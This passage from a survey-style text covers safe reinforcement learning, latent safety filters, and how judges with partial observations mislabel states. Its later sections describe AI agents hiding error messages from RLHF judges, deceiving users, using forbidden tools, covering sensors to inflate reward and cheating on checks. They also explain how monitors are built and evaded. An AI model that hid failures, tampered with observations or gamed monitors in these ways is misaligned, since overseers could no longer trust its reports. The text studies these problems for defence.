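Attacks may also build up over time, with each alteration close to the previous one. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, train a network to estimate the worst cost that such an attack could cause, and use this estimate in the safety constraint. They compared their method with training against cost-raising attacks:

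| Task | Gradual attack: older training | Gradual attack: TCRL | Cost-raising attack: older training | Cost-raising attack: TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Each method had the lower average cost against the attack it was designed for. The gradual attack was meant to lower reward as well as raise cost, but the TCRL agents earned more reward under it than without any attack, for example 900 instead of 760 on Car-Run. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the agents' defensive strategy, but it may also mean that the gradual attack was not the worst possible one.

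### Certificates for reward and for safety

Training results depend on the attacks that researchers happened to try, which is the main argument for certificates. Many certificates, however, guarantee reward instead of safety. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, calculate a lower bound on a risk-averse measure of reward:

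(1/β) × log E[exp(βR)]

R is the total reward and β is a negative number. When β is near zero, the measure is roughly the average reward minus a penalty proportional to the reward's variance. If the average is 100, the variance is 200 and β = −0.1, the measure is about 90. Increasing risk aversion in training first raised the certified bound, then lowered it as the policies became too cautious. The derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation, so it does not directly cover an attacker who waits for a critical moment.

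A reward certificate can be correct and still provide no information about safety. Suppose someone had certified that the car in Liu and colleagues' Car-Run test would earn an average reward of at least 550 under attack. The attacked car earned 625, which would have met that bound, but it also accumulated a cost of 184.

A guarantee on average reward can also limit the probability of an accident if the reward includes a large penalty for accidents. If a run without a crash earns at most 100 and a crash always subtracts at least 1,000 from that, a certified average reward of 90 means that the car crashes in at most 1% of runs. This satisfies a chance constraint that allows crashes in 1% of runs. A hard constraint would need the certified average to equal the maximum of 100, which a policy can rarely achieve. The certificate from Wu and colleagues avoids this problem because it checks each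 simulated state against the unsafe set instead of using reward.

GS and colleagues certify the task and safety together, counting a run as a failure if the robot either misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. Neither check is enough alone, since one simulated four-legged robot failed its task in only 1.5% of runs but exceeded its safety budget in 99.8%. A robot that ended every run immediately could have a perfect safety record without ever completing its task. Another four-legged robot had no safety violations in 10,000 runs and failed its task in 0.8% of them. This gave an upper bound of about 1% on its combined failure rate, with 90% confidence after accounting for all the conditions tested.

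This is a statistical bound, valid only for the conditions that produced the runs. When GS and colleagues add noise, the bound covers only noise drawn in the same way. An attacker may choose a sequence of errors that random sampling would almost never produce, so 10,000 successful runs cannot rule out a violation under attack.

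## What if the state representation is itself learned from observations?

The guarantees so far start from state variables that an engineer has chosen, such as a car's position and speed. Even the image-based driving policy that Wu and colleagues certified learned to predict positions that the researchers had named in advance. For a robot that handles a bag of sweets or a pan of wax, nobody may know how to write down the relevant variables, so researchers let a neural network learn a representation. A safety constraint can then fail in a new way, because the network may leave out the variable that the constraint applies to.

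### How a latent safety filter works

A world model is a group of networks that learn to predict what a robot's sensors will record after each action. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, study a version with four parts:

- An encoder compresses the latest observation, together with a summary of earlier ones, into a latent state z. In their main experiment z is a list of 544 numbers.
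- A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action.
- A decoder turns a latent state back into an image. Training penalises any difference from the recorded image, so z has to keep enough information to redraw it.
- A failure classifier ℓ(z) learns from observations labelled safe or unsafe, and returns a negative number when z is unsafe.

A latent safety filter, the method Nakamura and colleagues used for the bag of sweets, computes a reachability value function from these parts. No equation of motion is available, so a learning algorithm is trained on the world model's predictions. It learns V(z), the smallest safety margin still to come, and a fallback policy trained to maximise this margin. While the robot runs, the filter predicts the latent state the proposed action would lead to and switches to the fallback policy if the value there is too low.

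The constraint, the predictions and the fallback policy therefore all depend on what z contains. Training favours information that helps reconstruct images, which may not include the temperature of a pan. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly notes that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe.

Leaving a variable out of the model is worse than being uncertain about its value. The kitchen robot could be unsure whether a pan was hot because its model had a variable for temperature and its belief gave "hot" a probability. Without that variable, there would be no such probability, and a filter that guards against the worst case over all plausible latent states would not help, since none of those states would represent a hotter pan.

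### A pan of wax and a bottle of rice

Kim and colleagues tested latent safety filters on a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. They labeled a moment unsafe if the average brightness of the wax in an infrared camera's image exceeded 0.75. One filter received both ordinary and infrared images, and another received only ordinary images. Each filter was tested in 20 trials. The filter with infrared images lifted the pan every time, while the filter without them failed to lift it in 17 trials.

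The camera-only filter detected the danger, but its fallback policy had learned not to lift the pan because its world model wrongly predicted that lifting it would lead to a failure. On held-out recordings, the filter's classifier labeled almost no unsafe states as safe, but in 13.1% of all cases it labeled a safe state as unsafe. The filter also tended to intervene early, at an average brightness of 0.587.

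In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle warms up on a hot plate and fails if its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Infrared images show the heat at all times, while ordinary images show a burn only after the vehicle has left the plate. A filter trained on both kinds of image drives the vehicle off the plate in time. For a filter trained on ordinary images alone, the training data shows burns only after the vehicle leaves, so the filter avoids those images by keeping the vehicle on the plate, where it burns.

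The designer of this filter wrote a constraint on the true state, and every label was correct, but the learned filter enforced something close to a constraint on observations.

Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the observations do not reveal the current value of the variable that matters. In a prediction gap, the observations show the failure clearly once it happens but do not allow the model to anticipate it. Their example is a robot that pours rice from an opaque bottle. The camera clearly shows spilled rice but cannot show whether there is any rice in the bottle. A model that used only the camera rated over half of the actions that caused a spill as unlikely to cause one. A second model also received images from a touch sensor, which carry some evidence about the bottle's contents.

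### How much does an observation reveal about safety?

A designer would like to detect an estimation gap before the wax overheats. Kim and colleagues propose to measure the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, the uncertainty about it before seeing the observation. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing I by H(Y) gives the fraction of the uncertainty that the observation removes.

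H(Y | X) depends on the true probability of danger given each image, which nobody knows. The researchers therefore train a simple classifier Q on the encoder's output to estimate this probability, and measure its cross-entropy, the average of −log Q(correct label). The cross-entropy equals H(Y | X) plus a term for the errors in Q, and that term is never negative. It follows that

I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

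so the measured value is a lower bound on the true one. For the wax, the results were:

| Observation | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 0.221 | 0.870 |
| Infrared camera | 0.801 | 0.969 |
| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 |

Judged by accuracy, the ordinary camera looks slightly worse than the infrared one. By mutual information it is less than a third as good.

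Accuracy is misleading here because unsafe moments are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 images show unsafe wax. The wax looks melted in 20 images, of which 8 are unsafe, and solid in the other 80, of which 2 are unsafe. The best guess is "safe" in both cases, since even melted wax is safe more often than not. A classifier that always guesses "safe" is right 90% of the time and never detects a danger. The uncertainty falls from 0.469 bits to

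0.2 × 0.971 + 0.8 × 0.169 = 0.329 bits

so the appearance of the wax removes only 30% of it.

A low score is a warning that can have several causes. The temperature may be missing from the image, the encoder may have dropped it, or it may be present in a form that a simple classifier cannot use. The score is also computed on each image separately, although the latent state carries information from earlier images. The wax scores come from only four test recordings.

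The score also does not detect a prediction gap. An image of spilled rice is excellent evidence that rice has been spilled, so the camera could score well while the model failed to predict any spill. To find the gap, a designer has to let the model predict several steps ahead and compare its predictions with what happened.

### Training with an extra sensor

Kim and colleagues propose to address an estimation gap by using the infrared camera only during training. The encoder receives ordinary images, but the decoder must reconstruct both the ordinary and the infrared ones. The latent state must therefore include an estimate of the temperature, based on what the robot has done and on how temperatures changed in the training data.

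| Images in use | Infrared in training | Pan lifted | Safe cases called unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 3 of 20 | 13.1% |
| Ordinary | yes | 20 of 20 | 7.7% |
| Ordinary and infrared | yes | 20 of 20 | 0.1% |

The improvement came from the model's account of cause and effect, which now included the fact that lifting a pan cools it. It did not come from better images, since a single ordinary image still removed about 15% of the uncertainty with the new encoder.

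The drawback is poor timing. A filter with infrared intervenes just before the wax overheats. The filter that had infrared only in training intervened at widely varying temperatures, usually much too early, because it still could not measure how hot the wax was. Lifting a pan too soon wastes a little time, but such a filter would hinder a robot that must keep a pan hot. The method also works only if someone suspected that temperature matters and recorded it.

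*PIGDreamer* (Huang, 2025) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning by aligning the agent's latent state with information available only during training. Its agents outperformed existing safe reinforcement learning methods.

For the rice, Kim and colleagues leave the world model unchanged and adjust the threshold at which the robot stops. Before each movement, the model predicts the next 16 time steps and the highest probability of a spill during them. If this probability is below the threshold, the robot carries out the first half of the movement and plans again. Otherwise it holds still. The researchers set the threshold by conformal calibration on 50 recordings, so that the robot should accept at most 12% of spill-causing movements.

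The camera-only model had given many real spills a very low probability, so its threshold had to be 2%. With the touch sensor, a threshold of 24% met the same target. Both versions have the same guarantee, but the camera-only robot makes fewer harmless movements. It has to hold still whenever its model gives a spill at least a 2% chance, which will often happen when the bottle is empty. The guarantee is modest, since it allows one dangerous movement in eight and applies to each movement separately.

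### When does a missing variable leave a trace?

A world model trained on images can reflect the effect of a variable that no image shows. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion may deliver the egg or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which the robot cannot observe. Because the training data contain both outcomes after similar images, the world model learns to predict a range of outcomes for this motion, even though it has no variable for oil.

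Seo and Bajcsy's filter uses this spread to plan for the worst plausible outcome instead of the typical one. The latent space also contains points that correspond to no physical situation, and a filter that guarded against those would forbid almost everything. They therefore limit the search to outcomes close to the model's prediction, exclude latent states unlike the training data, and use conformal calibration to set the limits. On a real robot arm, this cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

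If conditions change after training, the model may make wrong predictions with high confidence. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next observation. When recent errors are large, the paper's safety filter searches a wider region around the prediction and acts on the lowest safety value it finds there. The filter was tested on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. A filter that relied on disagreement between several networks crashed, because the networks all made the same wrong prediction. With the new filter, the measured error rose as soon as the car reached the zone, and the car steered away in time. The guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the filter's allowance, but it does not directly limit how often the car collides.

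Both filters work only if the missing variable changes something that the encoder keeps. *Latent Safety Filters*, the paper by Mootz and colleagues that gave the earlier example of a sensor missing one coordinate, also has a more physical case. A cart balances a pole on a track that ends 2 m to either side of the centre. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it is changing. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on the force applied to the cart but not on where the cart is, so a model of the pole alone can be exact. Two runs that start with the pole in the same position but the cart in different places produce identical latent states and identical prediction errors. The cart leaves one end of the track after 9.0 seconds in one run and the opposite end after 1.8 seconds in the other.

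A monitor of prediction errors would detect nothing unusual in either run, because the model predicts just as accurately without the cart's position, which is the only thing the safety constraint is about.

### Margins for a lossy representation

Suppose a designer has a barrier function φ(z) on the latent state and a controller that keeps φ from falling below zero according to the latent model. The physical system can still become unsafe, because the latent state may move differently than the model predicts and because physical states with the same z may not be equally safe. The designer needs a separate margin for each of these problems.

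Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, derive the margin for prediction errors. The controller ensures that φ falls no faster than αφ under the latent model. If the true rate of change of z differs from the model's by at most γ, and φ changes by at most L per unit of z, then in reality

φ̇ ≥ −αφ − Lγ

The right-hand side is zero when φ = −Lγ/α. At that level φ cannot fall any further, so the designer needs a margin of Lγ/α.

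Their example has two vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The full state has six numbers, a position and heading for each vehicle. The latent state has three, the relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading. With γ = 1, L = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the filter uses a minimum distance of 5. In a simulation where a disturbance constantly pushed the vehicles together, the controlled vehicle reached its target without getting too close to the other. The researchers chose this encoder by hand, and it keeps all the information needed to check the constraint, because the distance between the vehicles can be calculated from their relative position.

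A learned encoder may not be so well chosen. The set of all states that share one latent value is called a fiber. Lutkus and colleagues count a latent value as safe only if no unsafe state lies on its fiber, which is correct but gives no idea how much the encoder has lost. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues put a number on it. They pick a reference state on each fiber and define the fiber defect D as the largest amount by which true safety h can fall below its reference value at any reachable state on the same fiber. If φ does not overstate safety at the reference states, then

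h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

where D is the largest defect of any reachable fiber. The proof takes one line: φ is at least −Lγ/α, safety at the reference state is at least φ, and the true state is at most D less safe than that. To keep h above zero, the filter has to add both margins to its barrier.

Whether D is finite depends on what the hidden part of the state does over time. Take h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, with an encoder that keeps only x₁. Let x₁ stay at 0.5, and let the hidden x₂ start no higher than 0.8, grow at a rate of x₁ and decay at a rate of a × x₂. The reference state has x₂ = 0, so the latent barrier reads 0.5 throughout:

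| Decay rate a | Limit on x₂ | Fiber defect | Lowest true safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | none | infinite | no limit |

A hidden quantity that dies away quickly, such as heat in a thin pan, requires only a modest margin. But if safety depends on a hidden quantity that builds up without limit, no certificate based on the latent state is possible. For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, such a certificate is possible exactly when safety doesn't depend on a quantity of this second kind.

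They also trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole. All of them learned to predict the latent state and imitate an expert controller, and half were also required to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. In use, 59 of the 60 kept the cart on the track, so driving performance barely distinguished the two groups, and their prediction errors overlapped. But the median estimated defect was 0.803 for the plain encoders and 0.032 for the others, on a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at the ends. After both margins were subtracted, the bound could certify at least one cart position as safe for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra requirement, but for none of the 29 plain encoders that stayed on the track. These figures come from samples, so they can reveal that an encoder is bad but can't guarantee that it is good.

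### The overlap of a latent representation

Calculating a fiber defect requires the true state and a formula for safety. A designer who learns the state representation from camera images usually has only a log of actions that turned out safe or unsafe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) introduces a measure that needs only this log.

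A filter that receives only z makes the same decision for every state on a fiber. If an action is safe in only some of those states, the filter, like a rule based on the boiler's gauge, is too strict or too lax. But real logs almost never contain the same latent value twice, so the researchers group similar latent values and similar actions into cells and consider filters that make one decision per cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action.

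For example, suppose a log contains 100 safe actions and 20 unsafe ones:

| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions | Decision if no unsafe action may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | accept |
| B | 30 | 5 | refuse |
| C | 20 | 1 | refuse |
| D | 10 | 14 | refuse |

The overlap is (30 + 20 + 10) ÷ 100 = 60%. No filter with one decision per cell can do better, because to stop every unsafe action it must refuse cells B, C and D, including the 60 safe actions in them. Refusing only those three cells achieves 60%. The same argument works for any table. In cell C, the filter refuses 20 safe actions to stop a single unsafe one. A better encoder that put this unsafe action in its own cell would lower the overlap to 40%.

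The researchers used this measure to compare three ways of building a filter. In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The camera images show the block, but the ball's position and speed do not reveal it. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. The first design trains a classifier on the latent state of the planner's world model, whose training used no safety labels. The second adds the labels to the world model's own training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder for the filter on safety labels. The researchers calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

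| | Planner's latent state | Labels added to world model | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, block only | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |

With no filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of runs ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The separate encoder prevented most of these collisions without reducing the number of goals reached. But it let more runs end at a wall than the other two filters, which often stopped the ball altogether.

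The overlap is much higher than the share of safe actions that the filters refused, because a trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell and these filters were allowed to miss 2% of unsafe actions. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. Doubling the number of latent cells from 100 to 200 lowered it to about 85%, 80% and 37%, and if every action had its own cell, it would be zero for any encoder. The overlap can therefore rank encoders at the same resolution, but a figure such as 96% means little by itself. The ranking has so far been tested in one maze with one world model.

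The row for the block shows that a filter calibrated to an overall rate can still fail on one hazard. The filter on the planner's latent state met its 2% target, accepting 1.8% of all unsafe actions, but it accepted 15.3% of those that only the block made unsafe. Most collisions in the log presumably involve walls, which never move, so a filter can reach 2% overall by rejecting actions that would hit walls, without accounting for the block.

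### Did the encoder discard it, or did the sensor never record it?

Every image in the maze experiment showed the block, so the poor results of the first design must have come from the encoder. The researchers confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state treated both scenes the same in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter with the separate encoder, which received the same images, judged both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

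Training an encoder to keep information needed for control does not necessarily make it keep information needed for safety. The planner's encoder had been trained with a technique meant to stop it from discarding important information. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) adds a network that infers the robot's actions from the first and last latent states of a sequence. This encourages the encoder to keep whatever the actions affect, especially motions that grow over time. A push moves the ball but not the block, which may be why the encoder still dropped the block.

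A better encoder cannot recover information that the sensor does not capture. If two states produce the same observation, every encoder that receives only that observation gives them the same latent value. For example, no network can detect the hot vehicle's heat from a single photograph of it on its plate.

The wax falls between these cases. One ordinary image gives little information about temperature, but a sequence of images shows how long the pan has been on the hotplate, and the model learned to use that from training with infrared. This works only if the history differs between safe and unsafe cases. If two pans with the same history could have different temperatures, because one hotplate runs hotter than another, the robot would need a thermometer or would have to lift both pans early.

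A designer can look for the cause by training a second encoder directly on the raw observations and safety labels. If it succeeds where the first one failed, as it did in the maze, the first encoder discarded the information. If it also fails, the sensor may not have captured the information, or the second encoder may have had too little data. Recording the same events with an additional sensor can help determine which, if the designer has guessed what quantity is missing.

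## Who labels a hidden state as unsafe, and what if the judge sees only observations?

Training an encoder on safety labels helps only if the labels are right. If someone had labelled the pan of wax from ordinary photographs, an encoder could have reproduced every label and still missed the overheating. Labels come from four main sources:

| Source | Basis for the label | When it misses the true state |
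|---|---|---|
| Simulator | the simulator's own state variables | no variable represents the cause of harm, such as oil on a spatula |
| Extra sensor during training | a measurement the policy will not have in use | the sensor measures something other than the danger itself |
| Outcome | a crash, a burn or a laboratory test | the harm appears late, or luck prevents it |
| Human judgement | images, logs or a written answer | safe and unsafe states look the same to the person |

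A simulator gives exact labels for the states it contains, so Wu and colleagues could certify a driving policy against true collisions. An extra sensor can do the same for one physical quantity, as the infrared camera did for the wax. Outcomes are harder to use because they label whole runs, not individual states. If a car drives through a red light at an empty junction, a label based on crashes counts the run as safe. If a safety filter blocks an action, nobody finds out what the action would have caused.

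People label hidden states as unsafe when no simulator or sensor can. *RLHS* (2025) argues that training on human feedback can go wrong when the judge is uncertain about the current state or what will happen next. It proposes simulating the consequences before asking for feedback, but how well this works depends on the simulation's accuracy.

### How labels change the constraint

Let O(s) be what the judge sees in state s, and suppose the judge labels each observation safe or unsafe. The unsafe set that a program learns from these labels is

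{ s : the judge labels O(s) unsafe }

Two states that look the same to the judge get the same label, even if the policy and the classifier both receive the full state, because the labels don't contain the information the judge lacked. The designer therefore gets a constraint on the judge's observations instead of the intended constraint on states.

Suppose a kitchen robot burns its palm on a pan in 10% of runs. A judge labels the runs from a video that shows only half of the burns, so 5% of runs are labelled "unsafe". If the video always missed half the burns, the designer could correct the count by doubling it. But if the robot learns to turn its palm away from the camera, the labelled rate falls to zero while the true rate stays at 10%, so no fixed correction works when the policy controls how much the judge misses.

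### A judge who sees only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models. People compare pairs of runs, a program infers a reward from their choices, and a learning algorithm trains a policy to maximise that reward. In the paper's model, the policy sees the true state and the human judge sees only observations, the reverse of the usual arrangement in a POMDP.

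The judge forms a belief B about which run produced the observations. If G(x) is the true total reward of run x, and o(x) is what the judge sees of it, the run appears to be worth

G_obs(x) = Σ B(x′ | o(x)) G(x′)

where the sum covers every run x′ that the judge considers possible. The judge prefers run x to run y with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(G_obs(x) − G_obs(y))))

so a larger apparent difference makes the choice more predictable. The constant β determines how consistent the judge is. Given enough comparisons, a program can work back from the choice frequencies to the differences in G_obs. If observations are deterministic, ordinary RLHF therefore learns how good each run looks, and the policy maximises the average of that.

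In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers, which earns a reward of 1. It may then try to install CUDA, software for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also discard any error messages, but then a failure subtracts 6 instead of 5, because the user dislikes hidden failures. The extra penalty of 1 is an example value, since the paper lets it vary.

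The judge reads only the log. After a hidden failure, the log mentions the drivers and nothing else, just as it would if the assistant had stopped there. If the judge thinks that a hidden failure is 50% likely, the log appears to be worth

0.5 × (1 − 6) + 0.5 × 1 = −2

A visible failure is worth −4, and the judge values it correctly. With β = 1, the judge prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 88% of the time. A judge who knew the hidden failure was worth −5 would prefer it only 27% of the time.

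The same calculation gives the average value of each policy, true and apparent, once the drivers are in place:

| Policy | True value | Apparent value | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | *CUDA works 50% of the time, suspicion 50%* | | *CUDA works 10% of the time, suspicion 90%* | |
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

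When installing CUDA works half the time, the best policy is to attempt it and log any errors, but RLHF teaches the assistant to hide them. When the installation rarely works, the assistant should stop instead of attempting it. But a suspicious judge would interpret the resulting short log as a hidden failure, so RLHF teaches the assistant to attempt the installation openly, even though it will probably fail.

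### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues call these two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. The definitions use the judge's average overestimate and average underestimate of a policy's runs, and compare the policy with one that is truly optimal:

- Deceptive inflation: the judge overestimates the policy more than the optimal one, and the policy has a higher apparent value.
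- Overjustification: the judge underestimates the policy less than the optimal one, and the policy has a lower true value.

Hiding errors in the 50% case raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5. Trying openly in the 10% case removes an underestimate of 5.4 and lowers the true value by 3.5. Neither definition requires an intention to mislead.

Under the paper's central theorem, which assumes deterministic observations, a policy that looks optimal but is not must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, compared with a truly optimal policy that does not look optimal. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The policy RLHF selects has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the optimal policy, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger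 (deceptive inflation), its average underestimate smaller (overjustification), or both.

These failures match the two mistakes that a rule about the boiler's gauge can make. A judge is too lax if it trusts an ambiguous log and too strict if it assumes the worst. With the penalties above, the assistant hides errors unless the judge's suspicion exceeds 5/6 (about 83%). If CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of working, the assistant should stop, but no level of suspicion makes it do so, because stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while trying sometimes produces a visible success. Below 83%, the assistant tries and hides any failure, and above 83%, it tries openly.

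### When feedback determines the true objective

Ordinary RLHF treats the judge's choices as if the judge had seen everything. A program that knew the judge's belief could try to correct for what the judge missed. Lang and colleagues prove exactly how far this can go. Even with unlimited comparisons, the program can determine the true returns only up to a constant and any change that meets two conditions:

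- its average under the judge's belief is zero for every possible observation sequence;
- it can arise from assigning a reward to each state and adding up the rewards over a run.

In the paper's notation, these changes form the set ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, called the ambiguity. If the set contains only zero, feedback determines the true objective.

In the CUDA example it contains more. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. Suppose the judge considers both equally likely. If we add 10 to the value of success with error-hiding on and subtract 10 from the value of success with it off, the average stays the same, and so does every comparison the judge makes. When CUDA works half the time, the altered values make hiding errors worth 8 and logging them worth −1.5. No amount of feedback can rule these values out, and a program that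 adopted them would train the assistant to hide errors.

In another of the paper's examples, the judge's ratings leave no ambiguity about the objective, even though two different runs produce the same log. An assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a numerical library. If NumPy installs quietly, the log looks the same as if the assistant had never tried. Other logs have only one explanation, and their ratings determine the value of stopping after Python. If the judge believes the shared log has a 90% chance of being a quiet success and rates it 4.5 above that value, then success must add 4.5 ÷ 0.9 = 5. A program can therefore sometimes recover the objective despite look-alike runs, provided it can learn the value of their parts from other runs.

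Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated judge whose exact belief was available to the program. In the NumPy task, the assistant could also produce a long log, which proves success but annoys the user.

| Task and chance of success | Judge's reading of the ambiguous log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | hides errors | hides errors |
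| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | tries openly | stops (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | does not try | installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | installs with a long log | installs quietly (best) |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four settings, and the corrected version failed in one, where the ambiguity remained. The theory also predicts an ambiguity in the other CUDA setting, where Lang and colleagues attribute the corrected version's success to luck. These experiments confirm the mathematics in tiny environments, but they do not show that anyone could write down a real person's belief about a log with thousands of lines.

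Small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred returns unless there is ambiguity, in which case correcting for the belief can lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about a few relevant features instead of the whole state. They also suggest letting judges question the AI about what they cannot see, and combining many judgements from partial observations, which are easy to collect, with a few from full observations, which are harder to get.

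### Giving the judge's helper more to read

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes training the reward model on the same log the judge sees, for cases where people miss things only because they cannot see them. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model is trained on the full run while the judge sees only the log, so it learns to give a hidden failure the score of an innocent-looking log. A model trained on the log alone would instead learn how the judge reacts to what a log contains. It might then apply this to a complete record, including errors the judge would never have seen, though the paper presents this generalisation as a theoretical possibility.

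*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second language model, the monitor, to read the full record and report deception. A report must name the behaviour, cite evidence and explain how the evidence supports the accusation. A third model, the verifier, checks that the cited text occurs in the record and that the explanation follows from it. Verified reports reduce the agent's reward and increase the monitor's, while the monitor loses reward for false accusations and missed deceptions. The monitor learns faster than the agent, so it can adapt when the agent finds a new way to evade it.

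Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and large enough penalties, every equilibrium of this game has an honest agent and an accurate monitor. The result still holds if the verifier's errors are smaller than half the monitor's reward for a correct report and the penalties still outweigh the gains from deception. The three verifiers they tried had errors ranging from 18% to 49% of that reward, so one was only just under the 50% limit.

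In one experiment, agents answered questions by searching, but also had access to a forbidden tool that supplied the answers. The training reward depended on the final answer. These are the shares of questions on which the agents used the tool:

| Training | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Reward for correct answers | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
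| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 100.0% | 99.7% | 37.0% |
| Fixed monitor that cites evidence | 48.0% | 97.3% | 24.8% |
| Monitor that adapts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The monitored agents started from models that had already learned to use the tool, so training with the fixed monitors had to undo that behavior. With the adapting monitor, the agents stopped using the tool and answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without it, compared with 16% to 33% before training. For Qwen3-8B, using a smaller model as the monitor worked equally well.

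Training for reward can make some kinds of deception less common. In a role-playing task where agents had something to conceal from a user, it lowered Qwen3-8B's deception rate from 69% to 31%, although the paper's text describes a rise to nearly 100% in all tasks. The adapting monitor brought the rate down to 7%.

This method suits cases where a complete record exists but is too long for people to read. It would not have helped with the wax, because the ordinary camera did not record its temperature.

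### Policies that alter what the judge sees

An assistant that discards error messages changes the judge's observations but not its own. A policy can also alter the sensor that everyone relies on. A standard example is in *AI Safety Gridworlds* by Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), where an agent waters tomatoes that keep drying out and earns reward for every tomato that looks watered. When the agent steps on a grid cell containing a bucket, as if putting the bucket over its head, all the tomatoes look watered, so its reward rises while the plants dry out. A separate score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

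*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) repeats these tests with language models. In one set of runs on the tomato task, the agent's observed reward averaged 7.33 and its hidden score 3.51. The ratio was similar in a test where a supervisor is sometimes absent, with averages of 25.80 and 12.30.

A POMDP can represent tampering if the sensor's condition is part of the state. The designer can then add "the camera is covered" to the unsafe set, and a simulator can label those states. On a real robot, the label may have to come from the same camera. Lang and colleagues leave out a harder version of the problem, in which an AI controls the judge's observations by describing its own results. Their example is a system that manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing.

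Current agents vary widely in how often they exploit the checks on their work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan with 25 scenarios in which an agent could pass a check without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other developers had rates of 10% or more. Even at 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent opportunities to cheat would have a 55% chance of doing so at least once.

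### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model that predicts what a camera will show after someone tampers with it may represent the tampering internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train such a model to report the tampering. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the AI might predict both the theft and the reassuring image.

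The obvious method is to train a reporter, a network that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?". People supply the correct answers in cases they understand. But two very different reporters fit these answers equally well:

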